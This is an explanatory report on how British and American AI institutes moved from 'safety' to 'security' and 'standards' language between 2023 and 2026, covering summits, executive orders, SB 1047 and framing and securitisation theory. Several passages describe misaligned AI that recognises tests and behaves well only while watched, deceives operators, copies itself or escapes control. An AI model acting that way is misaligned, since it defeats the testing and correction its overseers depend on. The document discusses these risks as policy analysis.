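# From AI Safety to AI Security and Standards: How Governments and Advocates Changed Their Words, 2023–2026

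## What safety, security and standards mean, and what a name can change

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, including harm that nobody intended. Researchers used the phrase for years before governments did, mostly for the long-term problem of keeping very capable machines under human control. In November 2023 Britain founded the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests the most capable AI models. The United States set up an institute of the same name inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency. Both institutes have since changed names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

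Governments made these changes. People in universities, charities and companies who work to prevent AI disasters adapted to the new words or resisted them, and some had already argued for them. It is hard to judge how much money, access and influence these people gained or lost without knowing what a government commits to when it uses each word. Engineers used "safety", "security" and "standards" long before anyone applied the terms to AI, and the official uses differ from the engineering ones.

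### Accidents and adversaries

In engineering, safety means protection against accidents, and security means protection against people who intend harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. Alice sends Bob the message with a checksum, a number she computes from the message, and Bob repeats the computation. Suppose the message is the digits 4, 7 and 2, and the checksum is their sum, 13. If noise turns the 7 into a 9, Bob computes 15, which doesn't match the 13 he received, so he knows that something went wrong. But if an eavesdropper, Eve, changes the 7 to a 9, she can also change the 13 to 15, and Bob won't notice. To protect against Eve, Alice has to compute the checksum with a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

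Safety and security also rely on different evidence. To judge the risk of an accident, an engineer can collect past failures and estimate how often they recur. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain that this method fails against an attacker, because someone who finds a fault that chance would trigger once in a million uses may trigger it every time. Security specialists therefore plan for the worst case. As a result, the two fields can judge the same event differently. If someone "jailbreaks" a chatbot, tricking it into ignoring its rules, and gets a bomb recipe too crude to use, a safety specialist may not be concerned, while a security specialist counts it as a failure because the guardrail was bypassed.

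Institutions developed around the distinction between safety and security. Treaty negotiators kept nuclear safety and nuclear security separate, and each acquired its own laws and channels for sharing information. Qi and colleagues note that research funders made a similar division in AI. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such defences under a separate programme. Whether researchers described their work as safety or security could therefore determine which agency considered their application.

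The line is harder to draw with AI, partly because specialists use different criteria. Lin and colleagues go by intent, so unintended harm belongs to safety and deliberate attack to security. Qi and colleagues put more weight on what needs protecting. In their account, safety work protects the world from the system, and security work protects the system from hostile outsiders. If a terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a poison, the first criterion points to security because the intent is hostile, while the second points to safety because the target is people rather than the chatbot. The UK institute's name uses "security" in another sense, which covers AI risks with consequences for national security and crime. In that sense the terrorist's request is a security matter even if the chatbot works exactly as designed.

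The distinction between safety and security is hardest to apply to a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Lin and colleagues reasonably class misaligned goals as a safety problem, because nobody has attacked anything. But a capable misaligned system may act much as Eve does. If it can recognise a test, it can behave well until the test ends, and its developers then learn little about how it usually behaves. They need to assume, as a security specialist would, that the system understands the test. Qi and colleagues observe that adversarial thinking has become more important to safety work for similar reasons, particularly where the concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. For people worried about misaligned AI, the word "security" therefore describes many of the right methods but wrongly suggests that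 the threat is a hostile person.

### What a standard is

A technical standard is a document that sets out how to make, measure or describe something, such as a screw thread, the strength of a helmet or the steps of an audit, so that different parties get compatible results. Committees write most standards. At the International Organization for Standardization, national standards bodies send experts, many of them employed by companies, to negotiate a text, and the national bodies then vote on it. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a large customer requires it.

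NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It develops measurement methods, takes part in standards committees and publishes guidance, but it does not regulate AI companies. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, treats safety and security as two separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. According to Qi and colleagues, the framework refers readers to transport and healthcare for models of safety, and to NIST's own cybersecurity guidance for security.

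"Safety" and "security" name aims, while "standards" names a tool. A committee can write a standard for preventing accidents, repelling hackers or making file formats match, so the word "standards" in an office's title doesn't show which of these the office will work on. A focus on standards does favour hazards that somebody already knows how to measure, because a committee has little to vote on when experts cannot agree on a test.

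### The three groups of risk that official "AI safety" joined

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating deliberate or accidental harms from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who would disrupt, damage or steal them. Under these definitions, an AI security body would have done a small part of the institute's work.

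The broad word "safety" covered three groups of risk. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, and the paper's examples include cyberattacks, disinformation and chemical weapons. Social harms affect people in ordinary uses of AI, through biased advice, unfair decisions or false information. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. For this risk, the institute planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to attempts to intervene. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, covered the whole range in one sentence, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

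These groups had different specialists, who shared few methods. Someone who studies discrimination works with records of decisions about real people. Someone who studies loss of control often works with behaviour that models have shown only in a laboratory or have not yet shown. By the spring of 2024, people in Washington were already disputing how much the word "safety" should cover. Qi and colleagues describe a panel of the National AI Advisory Committee at which some speakers worried about ever wider definitions of AI safety, and others replied that nobody could meet the narrower aims without the wider scope. A broad term gives many people a reason to support an institute, but it also allows an opponent of any one part to object to the whole.

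### Legitimacy: who has to accept the word

Political legitimacy is acceptance, by those in power and the public, that a body or a field deserves its role, money and access. The sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished three kinds in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. For example, an AI company may accept government testers because they know things about weapons that its own staff do not. Moral legitimacy rests on the judgement that what an organisation does is right, as when citizens think that somebody independent of the companies ought to be checking them. Cognitive legitimacy rests on an organisation being easy to understand and, at the extreme, being taken for granted, as a country's fire brigade usually is.

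"Security" has a cognitive advantage over "AI safety". Every government already has ministries, committees and budgets for security, and a new minister doesn't need to be told why the state should be involved. Explaining "AI safety" to the same minister may require claims about future machines that he or she finds strange.

*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later review that Suchman co-wrote, takes up an older distinction between two kinds of challenge to an organisation. A performance challenge accepts the mission but questions the results, for example on the grounds that an institute's tests are poor or late. A value challenge questions whether the mission deserves support, however well the staff carry it out. A new name can do almost nothing to answer a performance challenge, but it may do a good deal to answer a value challenge, since it can attach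 the same tests to a mission the critic already accepts. It may also lose the support of other audiences. Deephouse and colleagues stress that different audiences judge by different criteria, which also change over time. An election can change them overnight. A civil rights group that supported an institute because of its work on bias has less reason to support one devoted to crime and national security.

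### Framing: what a word makes people notice

To frame a problem is to describe it in words that make some of its features, and so some causes and remedies, stand out over others. In the account that communication scholars still use, *Framing* (Entman, 1993), frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American news. Reporters presented foreign civil wars as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged them as atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side.

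"AI safety" and "AI security" imply different problems, causes, moral faults and remedies. In the language of safety, the problem is a powerful system that nobody fully understands. The cause lies largely with the developer, the fault is recklessness, and the remedy is to test the system and perhaps delay its release. In the language of security, the problem is that a criminal or a hostile state could get hold of a dangerous capability and use it maliciously, so the remedy is to keep them out. The developer is then a potential victim or a partner rather than a suspect. That could explain why some companies are more comfortable with the language of security, although their comfort is not evidence that they asked for it.

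Entman took his best-known evidence from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. That fell to 22 percent when the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die. Entman added that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes, because people seldom think of the missing alternative themselves. He also cited the sociologist William Gamson's point that once a frame has become an accepted term, anyone who insists on another term risks losing credibility or not being understood.

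The experiment supports only part of this argument. It measured one-off answers from people with no stake in the issue, whereas officials and lobbyists read a proposal closely and have interests in it. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers, who bring their own ideas. Renaming a government institute probably has its effect less through public opinion than through job descriptions, budget lines and whom officials think to invite.

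### Securitisation: when security becomes a claim to special powers

Scholars of international relations have a stronger theory about the word "security". In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver proposed treating it as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise or a bet does. A state representative who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver and his colleagues, including Barry Buzan, became known as the Copenhagen School. Stritzel (2007) quotes their mature definition of securitization, in which a political community comes to treat something as an existential threat to a thing it values, making urgent and exceptional measures possible.

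Securitisation theory has five parts: a speaker, a threat, a thing to be protected, an audience and exceptional measures. Suppose a prime minister tells parliament that a rival's AI programme endangers the nation's survival, and asks for the power to seize private data centres. All five parts are present, but this is still only an attempt. In the Copenhagen School's formulation, the issue becomes securitised only if the audience accepts it as such. Renaming an institute falls well short of that. The new name may prepare an audience for a later claim, or it may change nothing else, and the test is whether measures follow that would have been unacceptable before.

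Acceptance by the audience is also the weakest part of the theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, reports complaints that the founders never said how to recognise acceptance or whose acceptance counts. Tony Blair failed to win the British public's moral support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq but still obtained a formal vote from Parliament. For AI, the relevant audience might be voters, legislators, company executives or the intelligence services, and a speaker could persuade one of these groups but not the others.

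Wæver doubted that people with a good cause should want the security label. He used the example of the environment, which campaigners in the 1980s had begun to call a security issue because the word attracts money and attention. He acknowledged this appeal but listed several drawbacks. Environmental damage is mostly unintentional, whereas security has traditionally been about one party's will opposing another's. The label encourages centralised state responses, often through military and intelligence bodies, where changes in ordinary economic life might work better. It also encourages people to look for threats from abroad and overlook what their own country contributes. And state elites still decide what counts as security, so winning the label does not let campaigners choose the measures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, gives a similar warning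 that securitised issues are removed from ordinary public debate.

How far the analogy holds depends on the AI risk. A biased algorithm resembles pollution, since the harm is an unintended by-product. A terrorist using a chatbot is a deliberate adversary, as in traditional security. A misaligned system falls between the two, because its developers never intended a conflict, but the system could pursue aims opposed to theirs if concerns about misalignment are right. Wæver's objection about missing intention therefore loses some of its force here. His objection about looking abroad still applies fully, since a domestic company may well have built the system.

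### Three hazards in four vocabularies

AI hazards include a model that helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen, a hiring model that discriminates against some applicants, and a model that deceives its developers.

The founding paper of Britain's AI Safety Institute listed biological science, systemic discrimination and deception of human operators among the institute's first priorities for testing, so "safety" in the British sense of 2023 could cover all three. The science and technology ministry presented the paper to Parliament and took charge of the work. For biological risks, the evidence would be a model's "counterfactual impact", meaning how much it adds to what a bad actor could do anyway. Records of use and incident reports would reveal much of the discrimination, and laboratory tests would probe for deception. The remedies were mild because the institute was not a regulator and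 refused in advance to certify any system as safe.

In the language of security, the pathogen is a bioterrorism problem, and the interior ministry, the defence ministry and the intelligence services can all claim responsibility for it. Some of the evidence is secret. The hiring model is hardly a security concern unless somebody has tampered with it. The deceptive model is one if officials are willing to think of software as an insider threat.

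The order changes again with standards. The hiring model is now the easiest case. If it shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 15 of every 100 equally qualified women, two laboratories can measure the same gap, and a committee can agree on how to report it. A test for the pathogen case is harder but feasible, and would compare novices who use the model with novices who work without it. Deception is the hardest to standardise, because a deceptive model could recognise a fixed test once it is published.

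In this setting, national interest means a country's strength relative to its rivals. The pathogen matters if an enemy might make it, and deception matters if a foreign supplier might have hidden something in the model. A complaint about the hiring model may sound like an obstacle to adopting AI quickly. Deception in a domestic model gets little attention, for the reason Wæver gave. Some critics add that this vocabulary hastens a race between states.

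| Vocabulary | Ministry that takes charge | Evidence that counts | Remedy that follows | Hazard that drops out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Science and technology | Tests before and after release; reports of harm | Better safeguards, changes to the model, later release | None by definition, but all three compete for the same staff |
| Security | Interior, defence, intelligence | What the model adds to an attacker's abilities | Limits on access, protection of model files, policing | The hiring model |
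| Standards | Commerce | Measurements that other laboratories can repeat | Shared test methods, certificates, purchasing rules | The deceptive model, until experts agree on a test |
| National interest | Head of government's office, trade, defence | Comparisons with rival countries | Investment, export controls, limits on foreign models | The hiring model, and deception in home-built models |

These are tendencies, and the UK institute fits them only in part. Under its new name, the AI Security Institute lists six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. A pathogen clearly fits this list, but no heading names discrimination. Deception is still covered, since the institute asks how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how people can control systems that are "somewhat misaligned". The institute has also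 moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The word "security" may not have caused any of these changes, because ministers may have picked a name to suit priorities they already held.

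## 2023 and 2024: safety becomes the official word and then a partisan one

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computing, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

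The sentence did not say how AI might cause extinction, so scientists who feared engineered viruses and scientists who feared machines that nobody could switch off could both sign it. It covered extreme misuse and loss of control but left out social harms, although Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, added that governments also had to deal with immediate problems such as misinformation. The phrase "AI safety" did not appear in it, but politicians could now talk about extinction without sounding eccentric because the people building the technology had already done so.

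### Britain turns a taskforce into a safety institute

Britain already had a body that could work on AI safety, although ministers had created it mainly to promote AI. The UK government's April 2023 press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, presented the Foundation Model Taskforce as a way to spread systems like ChatGPT through the economy and to build "sovereign" capabilities. Ministers included safety because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they didn't trust.

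In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems, according to the ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Its seven-member advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions. The board also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Security officials were helping to steer the work more than a year before "security" entered its name.

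Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he quoted the extinction statement but told listeners not to lose sleep over it. He argued that leaders had to act because "so many of the biggest developers" were giving the warning themselves. He listed dangers from all three groups of risk, including terrorism, fraud, bias and a complete loss of control. He refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet understood.

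That refusal helps to explain why the word was easy to adopt. Under the name of "safety", Britain committed itself to testing models, and companies could welcome tests that gave nobody the power to stop a release. When the taskforce became the institute on 2 November, taking its third name in just over six months, the UK government published endorsements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was more candid about the politics in her foreword to the institute's founding paper. She called some of the risks "contentious and polarising" and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on the value of sometimes taking science fiction seriously.

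### Bletchley and Washington divide the risks

The launch coincided with the end of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and of the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They wrote that AI in housing, employment and justice raised questions of fairness, privacy and bias that governments needed to address. But they placed "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, where harm might come from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. The declaration therefore covered all three groups of risk but used "safety" chiefly for misuse and loss of control.

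President Joe Biden had made a similar division on 30 October in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The first of its eight principles was that AI must be "safe and secure", and a separate one committed the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights". Its most demanding rules concerned large models that might help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Until officials set a more precise threshold, a company that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to tell the government about the training, its protection of the model files and its test results, but it did not have to ask for permission. Biden's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents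 direct industry for national defence.

Vice President Kamala Harris then broadened the term. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech given in London on the eve of her appearance at the summit, Harris (2023) defined AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk". She asked whether a faulty algorithm that takes away a pensioner's health cover is not "existential for him", and made the same point about biased facial recognition that sends a young father to prison. Her examples of threats to humanity as a whole were cyberattacks and bioweapons. Although hers was the broadest official definition of safety, she did not mention losing control of AI, the risk for which researchers had mainly used the word.

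The definition was deliberate. In a background note kept by The American Presidency Project (2023), a White House official listed "Defining AI Safety" among the speech's goals. Two Democrats in Congress praised it as "inclusive" in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (2023). In the *Spectator*, a conservative British magazine, Colwell mocked it, writing that the full spectrum of risk apparently "means being alert to discrimination".

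In the same speech Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), in *At the Direction of President Biden*, gave it the job of developing standards and tests, particularly for the most advanced models, and of helping people authenticate AI-generated content. The department wrote of "emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" rather than listing the risks as the British had, and these terms were broad enough to cover weapons, bias and loss of control.

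### How safety came to suggest censorship

Critics had connected AI safety with control over speech before either institute existed. On 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen (2023) treated the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that it will ruin society as separate errors. Fortune (2023) reported that he answered the second fear by blaming a small group of "partisan social engineers", who in his view were using worries about hate speech and misinformation to build their own opinions into AI. "Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.," he wrote. He expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". If he was right, whoever decided what a model may not say would have more power over speech than any newspaper censor.

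The word "safety" was vulnerable to this charge because social media companies called the departments that removed posts "trust and safety" teams, and American conservatives had complained about those teams for years. Then, in February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms, apparently because Google had tuned it to show a diverse range of people. Google stopped it from generating images of people, and the pictures became the standard example of "woke AI". Neither safety institute was involved, but a company had adjusted a model for social reasons and made it less truthful, as the critics had predicted.

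The critics could also cite official texts. The British institute planned to study biased outputs and disinformation, Biden's order covered civil rights, and Harris had included misinformation in her definition of safety. None of this amounted to censorship. Biden asked for labels on AI-generated content, and the institutes could not force a company to change a model. But governments themselves had connected safety to disputes over speech.

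Donald Trump took up the complaint while campaigning. At a rally late in 2023, he promised to repeal Biden's order and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech" of American citizens (Defense One, 2024). In July 2024 the Republican Party added the repeal to its platform, calling the order "dangerous" and saying that it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas". The party proposed "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

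The platform's complaint about left-wing ideas was aimed at work on social harms. By then the order had led to guidance on the government's use of AI in public benefits and a rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes, the sort of measures Republicans disliked. They did not object to testing whether models could help make bioweapons, and the platform's two sentences on AI did not mention extinction. A government could therefore satisfy the complaint by dropping work on bias and misinformation while still testing models for weapons risks.

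### Doubts about extinction

The idea of existential risk had critics on the left as well as the right. Andreessen thought the whole idea came from films. He wrote that AI is a technology that people own and control, and that it will not turn into "killer software and robots that will spring to life". Safety researchers dispute that ownership guarantees control, because training might give a system goals that its owners did not intend. Whether training can do this is a technical question. Many people who worked on discrimination objected instead that talk of future catastrophe drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Harris took up that view in her official role, though she also accepted that the larger threats were real.

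Events at OpenAI then made AI safety look dangerous to investors. On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the summit, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the board. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Two of the directors who lost their seats, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement whose donors had paid for much of the research on existential risk. Many in the technology industry concluded that people afraid of human extinction had almost destroyed a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

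The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during the crisis, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm's review later blamed a breakdown of trust and found that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Toner has said, however, that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever the directors' reasons, opponents could now use the episode to argue that believers in AI risk could not be trusted with power. A government that wanted to keep testing models therefore had a reason to talk about hackers and terrorists, threats that were harder to dismiss as science fiction.

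### Regulation, large companies and China

Other critics objected to government control whatever the risk. One of their main arguments was regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. Andreessen borrowed an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers supported them because they profited from the ban. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" from start-ups and open-source rivals. He wrote that the "Baptists are naive ideologues" and that the bootleggers usually win. On this view, the names on the extinction statement counted against it, and the warnings from company heads that Sunak took as a reason to act were a reason for suspicion.

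In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, proposed SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. The bill covered weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and comparable damage by a model acting with little human oversight. It therefore dealt with misuse and loss of control, and did not address bias or speech.

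OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, even though Altman had signed the extinction statement. Anthropic was the partial exception, concluding after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The companies' opposition counts against the claim that the industry's leaders were using fear to get any regulation they could. It is still compatible with the capture theory, that safety rules mainly serve the largest companies, because a company may want rules written in Washington, where it expects to influence them, and dislike rules written in Sacramento. Altman had suggested a federal licensing agency to the Senate in 2023.

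The dispute didn't follow party lines either. The Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and Elon Musk, by then a Trump supporter, backed it. Many opponents feared the bill would harm open-source AI, since a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Amendments that exempted such copies didn't reassure them. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle a subject with implications for national security. Governor Gavin Newsom, another Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He wrote that smaller models might prove as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false sense of security.

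Biden's order met some of the same resistance. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, objected mainly to the procedure. He thought Biden's decision to act alone, with a "massive 110-page executive order", had politicised AI and ended a bipartisan effort to legislate. The Washington Examiner (2024) reported that others found the order too strict and feared the United States would lose its lead over China because of it.

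Andreessen had expressed the fear of China most strongly. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, as excerpted in a reader's notes, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China will achieve global dominance and the West will not. He wanted the big American companies to build as fast as they could. His argument is a serious objection to a long pause, but a weak one to a duty to report test results, which would slow companies less. Building a model first would also give no protection if nobody could control it.

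People who held these views wanted assurance that the institute would not become a regulator and that it would help American companies compete, so dropping bias from its programme would not satisfy them.

### A network of safety institutes meets after the election

The word "safety" was still spreading abroad while it was becoming partisan in the United States. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to build a network around "the science of AI safety". The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) mentions "AI harms and safety incidents" but doesn't list any of the three groups of risk, so governments with different priorities could sign it. That month, the U.S. Department of Commerce took a similar position in its strategy for the American institute, which was based on the principles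 that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that safety depends on science.

China had signed at Bletchley but did not join the network. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes that Germany and Italy, which had signed the Seoul text, were not among the first members, while Kenya was. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, just after Trump won the presidency. According to TIME, they chose to work on AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. Governments and foundations had already promised $11 million for research on the harms of AI-generated content, including fraud and child sexual abuse material. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised loss of control in a panel discussion. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, defended the word "safety" on commercial grounds, much as British ministers had in April 2023: "Safety breeds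 trust. Trust speeds adoption."

Her department's institute was already moving towards national security. Shortly before the meeting, it had announced a taskforce with the departments of defence, energy, homeland security and health to focus on nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The priorities did not include discrimination or loss of control. They were set under a Democratic president, before either institute had changed its name.

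## February 2025: Britain renames its institute

Labour won the British general election of July 2024 and took over the AI Safety Institute that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had founded. The new ministers kept the institute's name until February 2025. They changed it in the same week as a summit in Paris, a hostile speech by the American vice president and an agreement with one of the companies whose models the institute tests. Ministers described the change in four official texts, which differ on some of the points that mattered most to outsiders.

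### Opportunity before safety in Paris

The summit at Bletchley Park had been called the AI Safety Summit. The one that French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi hosted on 10 and 11 February was called the AI Action Summit, and its closing declaration covered far more than safety. In the text that the Canadian Prime Minister's office published, the signatories called for wider access to AI, less concentrated markets, better jobs and lower energy use. They wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praised the earlier summits, but the only danger they named in their paragraph on safety was to "information integrity", meaning the spread of false or misleading content. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Fifty-eight states signed, including China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission.

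JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on the second day. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He set out four aims: to make American AI the world's standard, to avoid excessive regulation, to keep AI free of "ideological bias" and censorship, and to create jobs. He also repeated two complaints that critics of AI safety had been making since 2023. Like Marc Andreessen, he distrusted large companies that ask for safety rules, and he mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black. He told the delegates that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

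Near the end of the speech, Vance said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", although "focus matters". He also spoke readily of security, promising to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. An allied government that wanted to keep testing models could infer from the speech that the word "safety" would annoy Washington and "security" would not. Vance also warned foreign governments that America "cannot and will not accept" tighter rules on its technology companies.

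Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the "harder questions" of national security. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Americans reportedly objected instead to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity and diversity.

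Britain's complaint was accurate, because the declaration contains nothing about national security. It is less clear why that kept Britain from signing a text with no legal force. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC he found it "difficult to pinpoint" what ministers disagreed with. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. A Downing Street spokesperson denied that Britain was following the Trump administration, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest." UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

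Macron defended regulation in his closing address, after Vance had left. DW reported that Macron too wanted to cut red tape but thought people would not trust AI without rules.

### Kyle's announcement in Munich

On Thursday, 13 February, Axios (2025) reported that Britain was about to replace "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. In a statement to Axios, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress". Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) quoted the same line from an advance press release. The line does not appear in the release the government published the next day or in Kyle's speech.

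Kyle gave the speech on Friday at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders, diplomats and military officials. The initials AISI stayed the same. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release for the announcement, said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

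Two practical changes came with the new name. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and one of the team's first subjects would be the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Ministers had announced plans earlier that month to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing such images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that this partnership would assess "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning knowledge that can serve both ordinary research and weapons.

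Kyle supported the new focus with the institute's own results. He reported that in 2024 AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on chemistry and biology question sets, and that testers had got around the safeguards of every model they examined. He mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose new model had surprised the industry a few weeks earlier, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". Britain would share these results with its allies but could not discuss them in public. This secrecy is normal for security work, but it makes the institute's findings harder for outside researchers to check.

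The institute gained no new powers. Kyle told the conference that its testing was "not a barrier to market access", and he said in the press release that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that its focus "from the start has been on security". In securitisation theory's terms, Kyle had presented AI to a security audience as a threat but had asked for no exceptional measures.

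### What the four official texts committed the institute to

On 24 February, ten days after the announcement, Kyle explained the change to Parliament in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee (Kyle, 2025), and in a written statement to MPs titled "AI Security Institute". The four texts share many sentences, so their differences are easy to see.

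| Text | Does the work change? | Bias and freedom of speech | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government press release, 14 February | It "won't change", but the focus is "renewed" | The institute "will not focus" on them | Not mentioned |
| Kyle's speech, 14 February | The name now fits what most people would expect | Staff do not look into free speech or decide what counts as bias | It "would be catastrophic" |
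| Kyle's letter, 24 February | The name "better reflects" the focus | The institute will not focus on them, and the ministry deals with them elsewhere | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
| AI Security Institute, written statement, 24 February | Staff have "always focussed" on these priorities | The work "doesn't centre on" them, and the ministry deals with them elsewhere | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |

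Only the press release, the text journalists were most likely to use, omits loss of control. On the evening before the speech, Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described the mission even more narrowly, as countering AI cyber threats, under the sub-heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security".

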